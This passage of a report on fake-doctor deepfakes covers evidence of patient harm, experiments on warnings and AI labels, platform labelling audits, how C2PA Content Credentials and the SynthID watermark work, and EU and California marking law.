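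Trust is fixed in the model, but people who see two doctors contradict each other may start to trust both less. If both weights fall by half, b/(b + c) stays the same and the user takes longer to reach it. If the user recognises the impostor, only *c* falls and the true statement gains influence. But a user who stops trusting doctors altogether will rely more on other people, and the outcome then depends on what those people believe.

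### Evidence of harm to patients

Believing a false health claim can lead to harm, but the harm depends on what people then buy, take or stop taking. The evidence on fake doctors consists mostly of individual cases. Swan (2025), a doctor and broadcaster with Australia's ABC, describes two cases in *Deepfake videos of Norman Swan are tricking people into buying unproven supplements*.

David Bell, who has diabetes, stopped taking his prescribed medicine after reading an article falsely attributed to Swan. It told people to replace metformin, a standard diabetes drug, with a supplement called Glyco Balance. This impersonation used only text and a familiar name. Janis, from Adelaide, saw a deepfake of the diabetes specialist Jonathan Shaw recommending the same product. She looked Shaw up, found that he was a leading researcher and ordered the supplement. The company charged her more than $300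 instead of just over $200 and set up a monthly payment without her knowledge.

Shaw also received calls and emails from people who wanted to stop their medication or buy the supplement. Bell was therefore not the only one tempted, but these messages don't show how many people did either. Karen Crawford, a nurse and diabetes educator, told InSight+, a publication of the Medical Journal of Australia, that the deepfake had caused a lot of confusion among people with diabetes.

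Financial records are also incomplete. The British consumer organisation Which? reports in *Deepfake doctors used to peddle weight-loss patches* that the national fraud-reporting service received 48 reports about fraudulent weight-loss injections between March 2022 and June 2026, with total losses of £10,993. These cover all kinds of fraud, including products that never arrived, so it is unclear how many involved a fake doctor. Buyers who are embarrassed, or who still think the product works, probably never report it. On physical harm, EMARKETER mentions that the older woman who bought a Rosabella product later found contaminated pills and said her health had worsened while she was taking it, but her account alone cannot establish the cause.

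The best large-scale evidence that a media appearance can change treatment involves a real celebrity. In January 2025, the actor Mel Gibson said on Joe Rogan's podcast that three friends with advanced cancer had recovered after taking ivermectin and fenbendazole, two antiparasitic drugs. No clinical trial has shown either drug to be safe or effective against cancer. UCLA Health's *Ivermectin prescriptions more than doubled after a celebrity endorsed it* describes a study of health records from more than 68 million American patients. Between January and July 2025, doctors prescribed ivermectin together with a drug of fenbendazole's type at twice the rate of a year earlier. Among patients with cancer, the rate was more than 2.5 times that of a year earlier.

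The study could not prove that the podcast caused the increase, and it counted prescriptions, not what patients took. It also could not show whether patients gave up proven treatment, but in *Ivermectin and gynecologic cancer*, doctors write that they have each lost patients who chose ivermectin over the treatment they advised. *Drug-Induced Liver Injury Following Co-ingestion of Veterinary Fenbendazole and Ivermectin* describes a liver injury in a patient who took both drugs for prostate cancer. None of this evidence concerns a fake doctor, and if Gibson persuaded people, he did so without a medical title.

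The usual experiments could miss harm from fake doctors even if it were widespread. Suppose one in every 10,000 views of the Instagram video about dissolving kidney stones led someone to put off treatment. Its 49 million views would have delayed treatment 4,900 times, but an experiment with 1,000 viewers would probably find no cases. Researchers could instead look for a change in health records, as the ivermectin study did, but they would need to know when and where a video spread. Platforms have that information but rarely share it. When Science Feedback asked all six platforms for a random sample of public posts, only LinkedIn supplied one.

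## AI labels and warnings on posts

A platform that leaves a fake doctor's video online can still add an AI label or a warning to it. For example, the Instagram video in which "Dr Huang" recommends coconut water for kidney stones could have the label "AI-generated" or the warning "This doctor does not exist".

A warning contradicts the video, while an AI label covers only how the video was made and leaves viewers to decide what that implies about the advice. Labels are easier to apply because software can add one when it finds a watermark or similar mark in a file, whereas a person has to judge a video before it gets a warning.

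### A warning before a fake witness

In August 2026, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues reported two experiments on warnings in *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, each with 1,250 participants in the UK. The experiments concerned a crime rather than health. Participants read a briefing about a fictional hit-and-run, and most then watched a deepfake of just under a minute in which a woman on a podcast said she had seen a local politician at the wheel. A control group read only the briefing.

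Half of the viewers first saw a warning that the video had been "flagged as a deepfake" and that its content was "likely to be false". The warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds. Everyone then rated whether the politician was guilty, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely yes), with 0 meaning "impossible to say".

In the first experiment, the warning lowered ratings of the politician's guilt by about 0.76 standard deviations, estimated from the published test statistics. But people who saw the warning and the video still thought the politician guiltier than people who saw no video did.

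This experiment also varied the witness's accent. British participants believed her more when she had an Indian accent and were less likely to think the video was fake, although the researchers had expected them to believe her less. Spearing and colleagues suggest that people notice flaws in a synthetic voice more easily when the accent is familiar. If so, a fake doctor with an unfamiliar accent might also be harder to spot.

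In the second experiment, a voiceover introduced the same woman either as Dr Anjali Patel, a respected local GP, or as a publicity-seeking socialite with convictions for fraud. The table compares each group with people who heard that she was a GP and saw no warning.

| Introduction | Warning | Fall in guilt ratings (standard deviations) | Share of the video's effect removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respected GP | No | 0 | 0 |
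| Respected GP | Yes | 0.73 | About a third |
| Convicted fraudster | No | 0.90 | About 40% |
| Convicted fraudster | Yes | 1.18 | About half |

Spearing and colleagues report the final figure, about half, and the others are estimates from their test statistics. The warning lowered ratings by 0.73 standard deviations for the GP but only 0.27 for the fraudster. The researchers had predicted the opposite. Many people had probably already discounted the fraudster's story, which left less room for the warning to lower ratings.

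This result is encouraging for countering fakes of trusted doctors, since the warning worked best against the most credible speaker. But even people who learned both that the video was a deepfake and that the witness was a fraudster kept about half of the belief the video had created. People often keep relying on a claim after learning that it is false if nothing replaces it, and the briefing did not name another driver.

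A platform could not use the second approach, discrediting the speaker, against a deepfake of a real doctor, because it would insult someone who never said the words. An invented doctor has no reputation to protect, so a notice that the doctor does not exist could discredit both the speaker and the video. None of these experiments tested such a notice.

A warning shown alone on a screen for five seconds gets more attention than most notices on a social media feed, so a platform's warning may achieve less than the reduction of about a third found for the GP.

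### Warnings about deepfakes in general

Clark and Lewandowsky also looked at how people used the warning. Their participants watched a fictional official seem to confess to taking a bribe. In each of the three experiments, about half of the people who accepted that the video was fake (45% to 54%) still judged the person guilty because of what it showed. In the two experiments with a control group, 10% to 12% of that group did so. These percentages come from small groups of 30 to 52 people.

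When participants explained why they thought the video was fake, they mentioned flaws in the video more often than the warning. The warnings may therefore have worked partly by making people look for flaws. Better video generators leave fewer flaws to find, so the same warnings could become less convincing.

The second experiment compared this specific warning with a general one, which asked people to be aware that deepfake videos exist. The researchers also put both warnings on a real recording of the same confession by an actor. The average ratings of guilt were:

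| Warning | Deepfake | Real recording |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.14 | 2.18 |
| General | 0.73 | 1.49 |
| Specific | 0.62 | 1.29 |

Both warnings lowered belief in the real recording as well as the deepfake. Belief in the deepfake fell further, which would mean people had become better at telling the two apart, but with only 34 to 40 people in each group the difference could be due to chance. The general warning made people less trusting of what they saw, but no more likely to think the deepfake was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky advise against using such warnings.

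*Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* (2023) reported a similar result from an earlier experiment. After a warning that at least one of the videos they were about to see was a deepfake, only 21.6% of participants picked out the fake and nothing else, and nearly half suspected more than one video. A banner telling patients to beware of fake doctors could likewise make them doubt real ones.

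### What an AI label changes

Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, compared differently worded labels in two experiments with 7,579 Americans in late 2023. Each person saw one social media post with an AI-generated image that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. Some posts carried a small banner below the image. After some unrelated tasks, participants rated how much they believed the post's main claim.

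In the first experiment, the banner "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, compared with 0.27 for "Manipulated" and 0.23 for "False". The gap between "AI-generated" and "False" could be due to chance. In the second experiment, a banner saying that the image was AI-generated and could mislead people lowered belief by 0.34 standard deviations.

The label's wording had a clearer effect on what people intended to do. "AI-generated" had no detectable effect on whether they would share or like the post, whereas "Manipulated" and "False" reduced both. An AI label may therefore make a fake doctor's claim slightly less convincing to each viewer without reducing how many people see it. Some participants said they did not notice the banner at first, even though they were shown only one post.

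Labelling an argument as AI-written seems to weaken it even less. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message that GPT-4o had written in favour of one of four policies, such as importing medicines or paying college athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it and others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no author label. On average, the messages raised support for the policies by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale.

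The AI label changed the message's effect by only 0.11 points compared with no label, although 94.6% of the people who saw the label believed it. Given the margin of error, the label could have reduced the effect by at most about two points, or about a fifth. The label did not significantly change ratings of accuracy or willingness to share either.

This may not apply to fake doctors, for two reasons. First, the label described the AI as an expert, which may have protected its credibility. Second, the label did affect older participants, and many fake doctors address older people. Older participants who read that an AI had written the message moved about 3 points less than those who read that a human expert had.

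Perhaps the two studies differ because a picture loses its value as evidence once viewers learn that AI made it, whereas an argument for importing medicines is just as good or bad whoever wrote it. But *It Works When It Works*, which reports two experiments on political images, complicates this explanation. Its AI labels made people think that humans had a smaller part in making the images, but didn't affect whether people thought the images were true.

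Earlier studies also disagree, according to the research survey *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024). In one, people found identical arguments much less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI than to a human, especially a human expert. In another, people disliked vaccine messages written by the model GPT-3 when they learned that an AI rather than a health authority had written them.

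When a fake doctor argues in a video that coconut water dissolves kidney stones, the picture adds only the impression that a doctor believes it. An "AI-generated" label removes that borrowed credibility if viewers conclude that the doctor does not exist, but they could also conclude that a real doctor used AI to make the video. None of these experiments shows which conclusion viewers usually draw.

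### Labels on true health information

In an online survey by Sun, Ma and colleagues (2025), 142 people read answers to health questions that either a human professional or a language model had written. The researchers labelled some answers from each source as human and others as AI, without telling participants that a label could be wrong. People trusted the model's answers more than the professionals', but they trusted answers labelled as human more than answers labelled as AI. The type of question (symptoms, treatment or general health) made no difference. A laboratory study with 40 people supported these findings.

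A fake doctor puts a language model's text under a human professional's name. If the effects of the text and the byline on trust add up, this is the most trusted of the four combinations of AI or human text with an AI or human byline. An honest AI label would remove the advantage of the name, but it would also remove it for a hospital that used AI to write accurate advice.

Other studies have also found that AI labels lower belief in true content. *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports that 4,976 people in the US and the UK rated headlines as less accurate when they carried an AI label, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or AI had written them. Participants took the label to mean that AI had produced the whole article without human help, not that the headline was false. *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling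 AI-Generated Media Online* reports two experiments with 11,044 people, in which labels on AI-generated images lowered belief in political news posts even when the posts were true.

In an experiment with 433 people and science posts in the style of Chinese social media, Lin and Zhang (2026) found that an AI label made correct information less credible and misinformation more credible. Both effects reduce discernment. This is one experiment, and no other study described here found that a label made false claims more credible, but it is a reason to test labels on true and false health posts together.

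Hiding the use of AI is also risky for an honest clinic. *Disclosure Dilemma*, an experiment on health messages, found that disclosing the use of AI made both the message and the organisation behind it less credible, but the organisation lost more credibility when people found out only afterwards. People who were told at the start that AI had written the message also remembered less of it. Labels therefore have drawbacks for legitimate health communicators, and a clinic has a reason to use them only if it expects patients to find out anyway.

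### What viewers conclude from a missing label

If some fakes carry a label, viewers may assume that unlabeled posts are genuine. Psychologists call the equivalent for fact-checks the **implied truth effect**. Pennycook and colleagues found in 2020 that putting warnings on some false headlines made people believe the headlines without warnings slightly more. This increase was about a third as large as the drop in belief in the headlines with warnings.

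Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan (2026), in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, tested whether AI labels have the same side effect. They showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six with real photographs and six with images that AI had made or altered. Two of the three groups saw a label on three of the six AI images, either "AI-generated" or "Misleading". Participants judged whether the event in each post had really happened, and the researchers converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1.

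Both labels lowered belief in the images that carried them by about 0.09, or 0.27 standard deviations. Belief in unlabelled images rose by 0.019, but most of that rise seems to have come from real photographs (0.024), where more belief is an improvement. Belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011, which is too small to distinguish from chance. The experiment therefore gives only weak evidence that labelling some fakes makes others more convincing.

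Another side effect of labels may matter more for health. For *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025) had 1,354 people rate news posts that paired true or false claims with human-made or AI-generated images. Labels made people less likely to believe false claims with AI-generated images, but more likely to believe false claims with human-made ones. They also made people more hesitant about true claims when the image was labeled. The researchers conclude that people relied too much on the labels.

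Labeling AI images could help sellers who make fakes without AI. Some of the invented experts in the Kilo advertisements appeared in ordinary stock photographs. An AI label would not apply to those pictures, so a viewer used to seeing labels on fakes might believe the photograph is genuine, and then believe the claim.

### How often platforms label AI content

In these experiments, the researchers put the labels on the right posts themselves. Several audits have measured how often platforms label the right posts. Indicator posted 516 AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube, and reported in October 2025 that the platforms had labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok recognised only the videos made with its own tool.

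Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled only 15 of 105. Labelling depended partly on which company made the generator. LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI, according to IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube missed images from Meta that Instagram recognised.

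In *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) describe a similar test from September 2026. They used ten AI tools to make 17 images and videos of a person walking down a street, uploaded them to four platforms and checked for labels after 24 hours. They also compared the platforms' rules as of August.

| Platform | Must users disclose realistic AI content? | Test uploads labelled | AI labels visible without opening the description |
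|---|---|---|---|
| Instagram | Yes, for video and audio but not for images | 14 of 17 | 60% |
| TikTok | Yes | 10 of 17 | 100% |
| X | No | 7 of 17 | 100% |
| YouTube | Yes | 5 of 8 | 82% |

Together, the platforms labelled 36 of 59 uploads, or 61%. This appears to be progress, especially at Instagram, although the two teams used different tools and methods. The test also favoured the platforms, because 15 of the 17 files still contained detectable marks from the tools that made them. Someone who wants to deceive can remove many of these marks or choose a tool that adds none.

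For that reason, a second measurement by Rijsbosch and colleagues is more relevant. They searched the four platforms for subjects such as war, floods and politics, and three researchers examined 400 of the resulting posts by eye. They identified 43 deepfakes, of which only 14 (33%) carried a platform's AI label. The researchers counted a post as artificial only if they could see clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. If platforms also miss those fakes more often, the true share with a label is lower than 33%.

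Neither audit looked at health videos. The labeled share may be lower still for fake doctors, because many labels come from the people who post. On Instagram and TikTok, users had added about 40% of the labels that Rijsbosch and colleagues found. An operator who needs viewers to believe a fake doctor is real has a strong reason not to label the videos, and the accounts that Science Feedback found on TikTok generally did not.

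Breaking a platform's disclosure rule has few consequences. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found that 13 platforms say they add labels automatically, but only a few take further measures against users who fail to disclose AI content. YouTube introduced a detection system in May 2026, but creators can remove the labels it adds unless those labels are based on more reliable signals. Only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, offered an appeal when they mistook human-made content for AI, so a real doctor whose video is wrongly labelled may be unable to get the label removed.

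Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI generators to put machine-readable marks on the output, with four more months for systems already on the market. It also requires people who use AI to make a deepfake to disclose this visibly, unless they act in a purely personal capacity, which a supplement seller could hardly claim to do.

The law uses "deepfake" more broadly than this report does. According to guidelines that the European Commission published in July 2026, a person in a video counts as existing if he or she could plausibly exist, so the rule would cover an invented AI doctor as well as a copy of a real one. The rule is hard to enforce, since a seller who is willing to invent a cardiologist will probably not label the video. The EU's Digital Services Act separately requires platforms to reduce serious risks. It lists prominent markings on deepfakes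 as one way to do so, but does not require platforms to use them.

### How much influence a notice could prevent

A notice reduces the total influence of a group of fakes only if a fake has one, the viewer notices it, and it weakens the claim. This can be written as:

share of influence prevented = share of fakes with a notice × share of viewers who notice it × share of the effect it removes

If 30% of fake-doctor videos carry a notice, half of their viewers see it, and it halves the videos' influence on those viewers, then notices prevent 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.50 = 7.5% of the total influence. The 30% is close to what the audits found for AI labels. The share of viewers who see the notice is a guess, and it may be too high for Instagram, where viewers have to open the description to see 40% of the labels.

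| Change to the starting case | Fakes with a notice | Viewers who notice | Effect removed | Influence prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 50% | 50% | 7.5% |
| Every fake has a notice | 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Every viewer notices | 30% | 100% | 50% | 15% |
| The notice removes the whole effect | 30% | 50% | 100% | 15% |
| The notice removes a third of the effect | 30% | 50% | 33% | 5% |
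| The notice removes a fifth of the effect | 30% | 50% | 20% | 3% |

Because the three shares are multiplied, doubling any of them doubles the result. The share of fakes with a notice matters most because it has the most room to grow and because it limits how much the other two can achieve. If 70% of fakes have no notice, even perfect notices on the rest, seen by everybody, can prevent no more than 30% of the influence.

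The third share is the most uncertain. In the experiment with the fake witness, a warning removed half of the effect only when combined with an attack on the speaker's character. The warning alone removed about a third when the speaker seemed to be a GP, which gives the 5% in the table. But platforms mostly apply AI labels to this material, and in Gallegos and colleagues' experiment an AI label removed at most a fifth of a message's effect and possibly none. With AI labels, the 5% falls to 3% or less.

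Labels on images may do better. In Wittenberg and colleagues' experiment, the label "AI-generated" lowered belief by 0.14 standard deviations, about a third of the 0.40 that the cold-water deepfake added in Lee and Hameleers' experiment. That reduction already includes people who missed the label, so labelling 30% of fakes would prevent about 10% of the fakes' influence. But the two experiments covered different subjects, and the first used pictures while the second used video.

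The calculation leaves out the possible rise in belief in unlabelled fakes. In Pawelczyk and colleagues' experiment, labels lowered belief in AI images by 0.091, while belief in unlabelled AI images rose by 0.011. If 30% of fakes had labels, the average reduction in belief would be 0.30 × 0.091 = 0.027 and the average increase 0.70 × 0.011 = 0.008, so the side effect would cancel more than a quarter of the benefit. The increase was not statistically significant, so the true side effect may be zero. The calculation also leaves out a benefit of warnings that discourage people from sharing a video, which is that fewer people see it.

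The 7.5% estimate also assumes that every fake gets the same number of views. Suppose a platform finds ten fake-doctor videos, one with 49 million views, as Dr Huang's video had, and nine with a million each. If it labels three of the small ones, 30% of the videos carry a label but only 5% of the views do, and the influence prevented falls from 7.5% to 1.3%. If it labels only the large one, 84% of the views carry a label and the influence prevented rises to 21%, provided that the label is there from the start. A platform with few people to check videos would therefore prevent more harm by labelling the most-viewed fakes early than by labelling a larger number of less-viewed ones.

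## Provenance records and watermarks

To label AI-made videos automatically, a platform's software usually looks for a provenance record attached to the file or a watermark hidden in the picture or sound. A provenance record can also help an honest sender by showing that a video comes from the hospital it names.

### How Content Credentials work

The main standard for provenance records is called Content Credentials. It comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose steering committee includes Meta. Suppose a hospital films one of its cardiologists explaining blood pressure tablets, using equipment that supports the standard. In outline, C2PA describes these steps:

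1. The camera writes a manifest, which is a list of statements about the file, such as when and with what device someone recorded it. An AI generator would state here that AI made the content.
2. The camera calculates a hash of the video and adds it to the manifest. A hash is a short code that comes out differently if anyone alters the file, however slightly.
3. The camera signs the manifest with a secret digital key. A certificate links the key to its owner, using the same technology that identifies secure websites.
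4. An editor at the hospital trims the video and adds subtitles. The editing program writes and signs a new manifest, which lists the original recording as an ingredient and includes its manifest.
5. When the hospital posts the video, the platform recalculates the hash, checks the signature and looks for the signer on a list of trusted signers. It can then show viewers an icon that opens the file's history.

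A valid signature shows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA's technical specification, *Content Credentials*, bases decisions about trust on the signer's identity. The signature does not show that the signer's statements are true, or that the cardiologist is right about the tablets. C2PA warns that provenance information "alone cannot tell you" whether content is accurate.

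The signer in these steps is a camera or a program, not a doctor. To protect privacy, the core standard leaves out the identity of the people involved, and a separate extension covers it.

The chain can also have gaps. If the editor crops the video in a program that does not support the standard, the old record no longer matches the file. Someone can later sign the cropped version in a program that does support it, and that signer then vouches for the crop even though the program did not record it.

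### How a watermark works

The best-known watermark is Google DeepMind's SynthID. *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025) describes the version for pictures and video frames, which had by then marked more than ten billion of them across Google's services. Unlike methods that shape the picture while a model generates it, SynthID adds its mark to the finished picture, so one detector can cover all of Google's models, including future ones.

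The system uses two neural networks. The encoder *f* takes a picture *x* and returns a copy, *f(x)*, with slightly altered pixels. The decoder *g* examines a picture and estimates whether it carries the mark. Engineers train the pair so that *g* recognises *f(x)* as marked and *x* as unmarked, under one constraint:

d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

Here *d* measures how different the two pictures look, and ε is the largest difference the engineers will accept. A larger ε would make the mark easier to detect after editing but also easier to see. The engineers also crop, compress and filter the training pictures so the decoder learns to find the mark after these changes.

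Whoever runs the decoder has to choose a threshold for its score. A low threshold catches more marked pictures but also flags more unmarked ones. Gowal and colleagues tested a version for outside companies on 10,000 photographs, with a threshold that wrongly flagged 0.1% of unmarked pictures. After 30 kinds of common edit, such as rotation, compression and added text, the detector found the mark in 99.98% of marked pictures, compared with 90.62% for the best of seven rival systems. When the researchers combined several edits at full strength, it found the mark in 98.06%, compared with 55.96% for the best rival.

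These results are impressive, but they come from still photographs and do not show how well the mark survives in a video that viewers have downloaded, compressed and reposted several times. Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a platform that scanned ten million unmarked health videos would wrongly flag about 10,000 of them. Gowal and colleagues reduce both false positives and missed marks by letting the detector decline to answer in doubtful cases.

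A correct positive result can also mislead. Google marks content that its AI tools have altered as well as content they have generated (EBU Spotlight, 2026). A genuine recording that a real doctor retouched with one of those tools could therefore get the same result as a fake.

Someone can try to remove a watermark by having another AI model redraw the picture. Gowal and colleagues consider perfect security impossible and try to make such attacks difficult and expensive.

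Each company's detector finds only that company's marks. EBU Spotlight reviewed the public detectors available in summer 2026:

| Company | Files it checks | Known weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Images, audio, video | Can miss heavily compressed or edited files, and missed a photograph of a screen |
| OpenAI | Images, audio | Cannot check video, or recognise files made before the company began watermarking |
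| Meta | Images, audio, video | Missed some of Meta's own images after cropping |
| ByteDance (TikTok) | Images, video | May miss files with a damaged watermark or stripped data |

OpenAI now uses SynthID too, but OpenAI's detector still works only on its own content. Someone who suspects a video is AI-made may therefore have to try several detectors, and if none finds anything, the video could still come from a company without one. Nvidia's detector does not need a watermark because it looks for statistical traces that AI video tends to contain, but EBU Spotlight got mixed results from it.

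### A watermark in a cancer video

In a Facebook video, the fake "Dr Alejandro Gómez" claims that four fruits starve cancer cells. Google's chatbot Gemini detected a SynthID watermark in the video, which already had more than 19,000 views, according to Maldita.es. One commenter had thanked the doctor for his advice. The watermark had apparently survived posting on Facebook, and whoever made the video had not removed it.

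The detection is strong evidence that someone used Google's AI tools on the video, but not that the claim is false or that Dr Gómez does not exist. Maldita.es checked both points separately and found no evidence that any fruit can starve cancer or that Dr Gómez exists.

### Where the marks fail

Provenance records are easy to lose. Gowal and colleagues note that software often strips attached data by accident, and that anyone can remove it deliberately. C2PA's remedy is a watermark hidden in the content, or a fingerprint calculated from it, that software can use to find a copy of the record online. This helps only if platforms look for the record. When The Washington Post uploaded an AI-generated video to eight large platforms, only YouTube told viewers that AI had been used, in a note tucked inside the video's description.

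Some AI tools never add a provenance record. In March 2026, Indicator found that Meta did not seem to attach Content Credentials to images and videos from its own generator, even though Meta sits on C2PA's steering committee. Meta used a simpler tag instead.

Marking is harder to ensure with open models, because operators can run them on their own computers and may be able to switch off the step that adds a mark. In Shykula and colleagues' detection test, the clips that people found hardest to identify as AI-made came from open models, so marks are most likely to be missing from the clips where viewers most need them. The human rights organisation WITNESS (2026) asked the drafters of the EU's code of practice, described below, to strengthen its requirements for open models.

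A maker can also put a new soundtrack on genuine footage, such as a doctor's conference talk. If only the voice is synthetic, a detector that examines the pictures will correctly find nothing, and one that examines the sound will find a mark only if the voice-cloning service added one. Google says it has brought the voice company ElevenLabs into its SynthID partnerships (Massin, 2026, *Google is signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice*), so clones from that service may become easier to detect. A human impersonator would leave no AI mark.

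Changing the sound would break any Content Credential on the original recording, but that would rarely warn viewers, because the maker of the fake can delete the broken credential and post the video without one. Few conference recordings have credentials, so viewers would not notice that one was missing.

Finally, a platform can receive a mark and show users no label. Andy Parsons of the software company Adobe, who helped to develop the C2PA standard, told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. Fortune (2024) reported that in May 2024 TikTok promised to label uploads that carried Content Credentials from other companies' tools, including OpenAI's. In Indicator's first audit, about a year and a half later, TikTok labelled only content from its own tool.

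Indicator's second audit helps to explain the poor labelling rates in the previous section. According to IPTC's *AI disclosure on social media*, the generators and the platforms often used different kinds of data:

| Platform | Recognised OpenAI's files? | Recognised Google's files? | Recognised Meta's files? |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Yes | Yes | No |
| Pinterest | Yes | No | Yes |
| Instagram | Apparently not | Apparently not | Some |

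OpenAI and Google attach Content Credentials but use different versions of the standard, and Pinterest could read only OpenAI's simpler version. Meta attaches a tag that IPTC developed for news photographs. LinkedIn ignored that tag, while Instagram seemed to read it and ignore Content Credentials. LinkedIn and Pinterest each recognised two of the three companies' files, which probably explains why both labelled 67% of the uploads. IPTC recommends that generators attach both kinds of data. If they all did, and every platform read both, several of these failures would disappear.

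There has been some progress since. According to EMARKETER's *YouTube's automatic AI labels test creator, advertiser trust*, YouTube's automatic labels now appear above the description of long videos and on top of short ones, and the signals that creators cannot dispute include C2PA data confirming that AI generated the whole file. The previous section covered whether viewers notice labels.

### What a missing record means

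C2PA answers "Maybe" to the question of whether people should distrust media without Content Credentials. The answer depends on how many genuine videos have them.

Suppose that a feed contains 1,000 videos of doctors, of which 900 are genuine and 100 are fake, the same proportion as in the earlier example about detection. Suppose also that no fake carries a valid record signed by a known hospital or doctor. If *a* is the share of genuine videos that do carry one, then:

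chance that a video without a record is fake = 100 / (100 + 900 × (1 − a))

| Genuine videos with a record | Genuine videos without one | Fakes without one | Chance that a video without a record is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 2% | 882 | 100 | 10.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 90% | 90 | 100 | 53% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 92% |

When 2% of genuine videos have a provenance record, a missing record is almost no evidence that a video is fake. Even when half of hospitals' and doctors' videos have one, more than four in five of the videos without a record are genuine. A missing record becomes good evidence of a fake only when adoption is very high.

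Signing videos helps much less if platforms strip the records. If hospitals and doctors signed 90% of their videos but platforms removed half of the records, only 45% of genuine videos would reach viewers with a record. The chance that a video without a record was fake would then be 17%, compared with 53% if platforms kept every record.

High adoption can also hurt real doctors who don't sign their videos. At 90% adoption, nearly half of the videos without a record (90 of 190) would still come from real doctors, perhaps those in small clinics or with older equipment. A viewer who dismissed everything unsigned would dismiss them too. C2PA says it does not want a two-tier system in which people universally trust unsigned media less.

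A single hospital can make its own records useful much sooner. Suppose 50 videos carry one hospital's name, and five of them are fake. If the hospital has announced that it signs its videos, and 44 of the 45 genuine ones reach viewers with a record, then five of the six without one are fakes. This works even if no other hospital signs anything. It protects the hospital's name and its doctors, but not against a character like Baba Matryona, the invented Siberian village doctor, who never claimed to work there.

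### What the law requires in December 2026

The duties to mark AI output and disclose deepfakes, described in the previous section, come from Article 50 of the EU's AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), often called the Digital Omnibus on AI, gave providers of generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 until 2 December to add marks, so the marking duty now covers both old and new generators. However, according to the law firm Cobalt, nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, so older videos of fake doctors can lawfully remain unmarked.

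The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) sets out how companies can meet these duties. Companies that sign it agree to attach signed data to their content and embed an invisible watermark. Slaughter and May's *Transparency of AI-generated content* explains that the code requires several layers because no single technique is good enough. Signatories must also forbid users to remove marks and, as far as technically feasible, keep existing marks when their systems transform someone else's file. IPTC reports that they must offer the public a free way to check content and, by 2 February 2027, make their detectors work together. Viewers might then not have to try each company's detector in turn.

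Signing the code is voluntary, but the duties behind it are legally binding. About 190 organisations had signed by the end of July, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Synthesia, a company that makes AI-generated presenters, according to the European Commission (2026). The Commission says that signatories can rely on the code to show compliance. The Digital Omnibus, however, states that such codes have limited legal effect and create no presumption that a company has obeyed the law.

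California's marking law, the *California AI Transparency Act*, took effect on the same day as the EU's, after an amendment postponed it from 1 January. It applies to AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) explains that these services must put hidden marks in images, video and audio, let users add a visible label and provide a free detector. The National Law Review notes that the law does not cover text, so an AI-written article under a real doctor's name falls outside it.

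| Rule | Who must act | Start date | In force on 5 December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: machine-readable marks, new generators | Companies that provide them | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| EU: machine-readable marks, older generators | Companies that provide them | 2 December 2026 | Yes |
| EU: visible disclosure of deepfakes | People and organisations that use AI professionally | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
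| California: hidden marks and a free detector | AI services with more than a million monthly visitors or users | 2 August 2026 | Yes |
| California: detection of provenance data in posts | Large platforms | 1 January 2027 | No |
| California: no knowing supply of generators that add no marks | Websites that offer AI models for download | 1 January 2027 | No |

The last row addresses the problem of open models. Mondaq's *New Obligations Under the California AI Transparency Act and Companion Chatbot Law* reports that, from January, a website that lets Californians download a generator must not knowingly offer one that lacks the required marks. The rule will not affect copies that people have already downloaded, and an operator can still download a generator from a website elsewhere. In 2028, California will also place requirements on makers of cameras and other recording devices, which could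 increase the number of genuine videos with a provenance record.

These laws mainly put duties on the companies that make generators. They should help investigators identify fakes from operators who use popular tools and don't bother to remove the marks, as the maker of the Dr Gómez video apparently did not. More careful operators can choose an open model or a small service instead. A doctor who finds a deepfake of herself cannot sue under the California law, because only state authorities can enforce it.

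### What a hospital can prove

Provenance records are most useful to honest senders. CAWG's *Identity Assertion*, an extension to the C2PA standard, lets a named person or organisation add their own signature to a file, separate from that of the camera or editing program. A hospital could use it to confirm that a video of its cardiologist is its own. If a platform preserved and displayed the record, a patient could tell that video from a copy in which the cardiologist seemed to recommend a supplement. The hospital could also sign a video that used the cardiologist's cloned voice with consent, and the record could state that AI made the voice and that the hospital approved the video.

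The patient has to know and trust the hospital already, because the record shows only who signed the video. A supplement seller could register a company with a name like "Heart Health Institute", obtain a certificate and sign every video of an invented cardiologist. Those records could be valid, since the videos would come from that company. A patient would have to check a medical register to find out whether the cardiologist has a medical licence.

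## Checking credentials, removing impostors and stopping the advertisements

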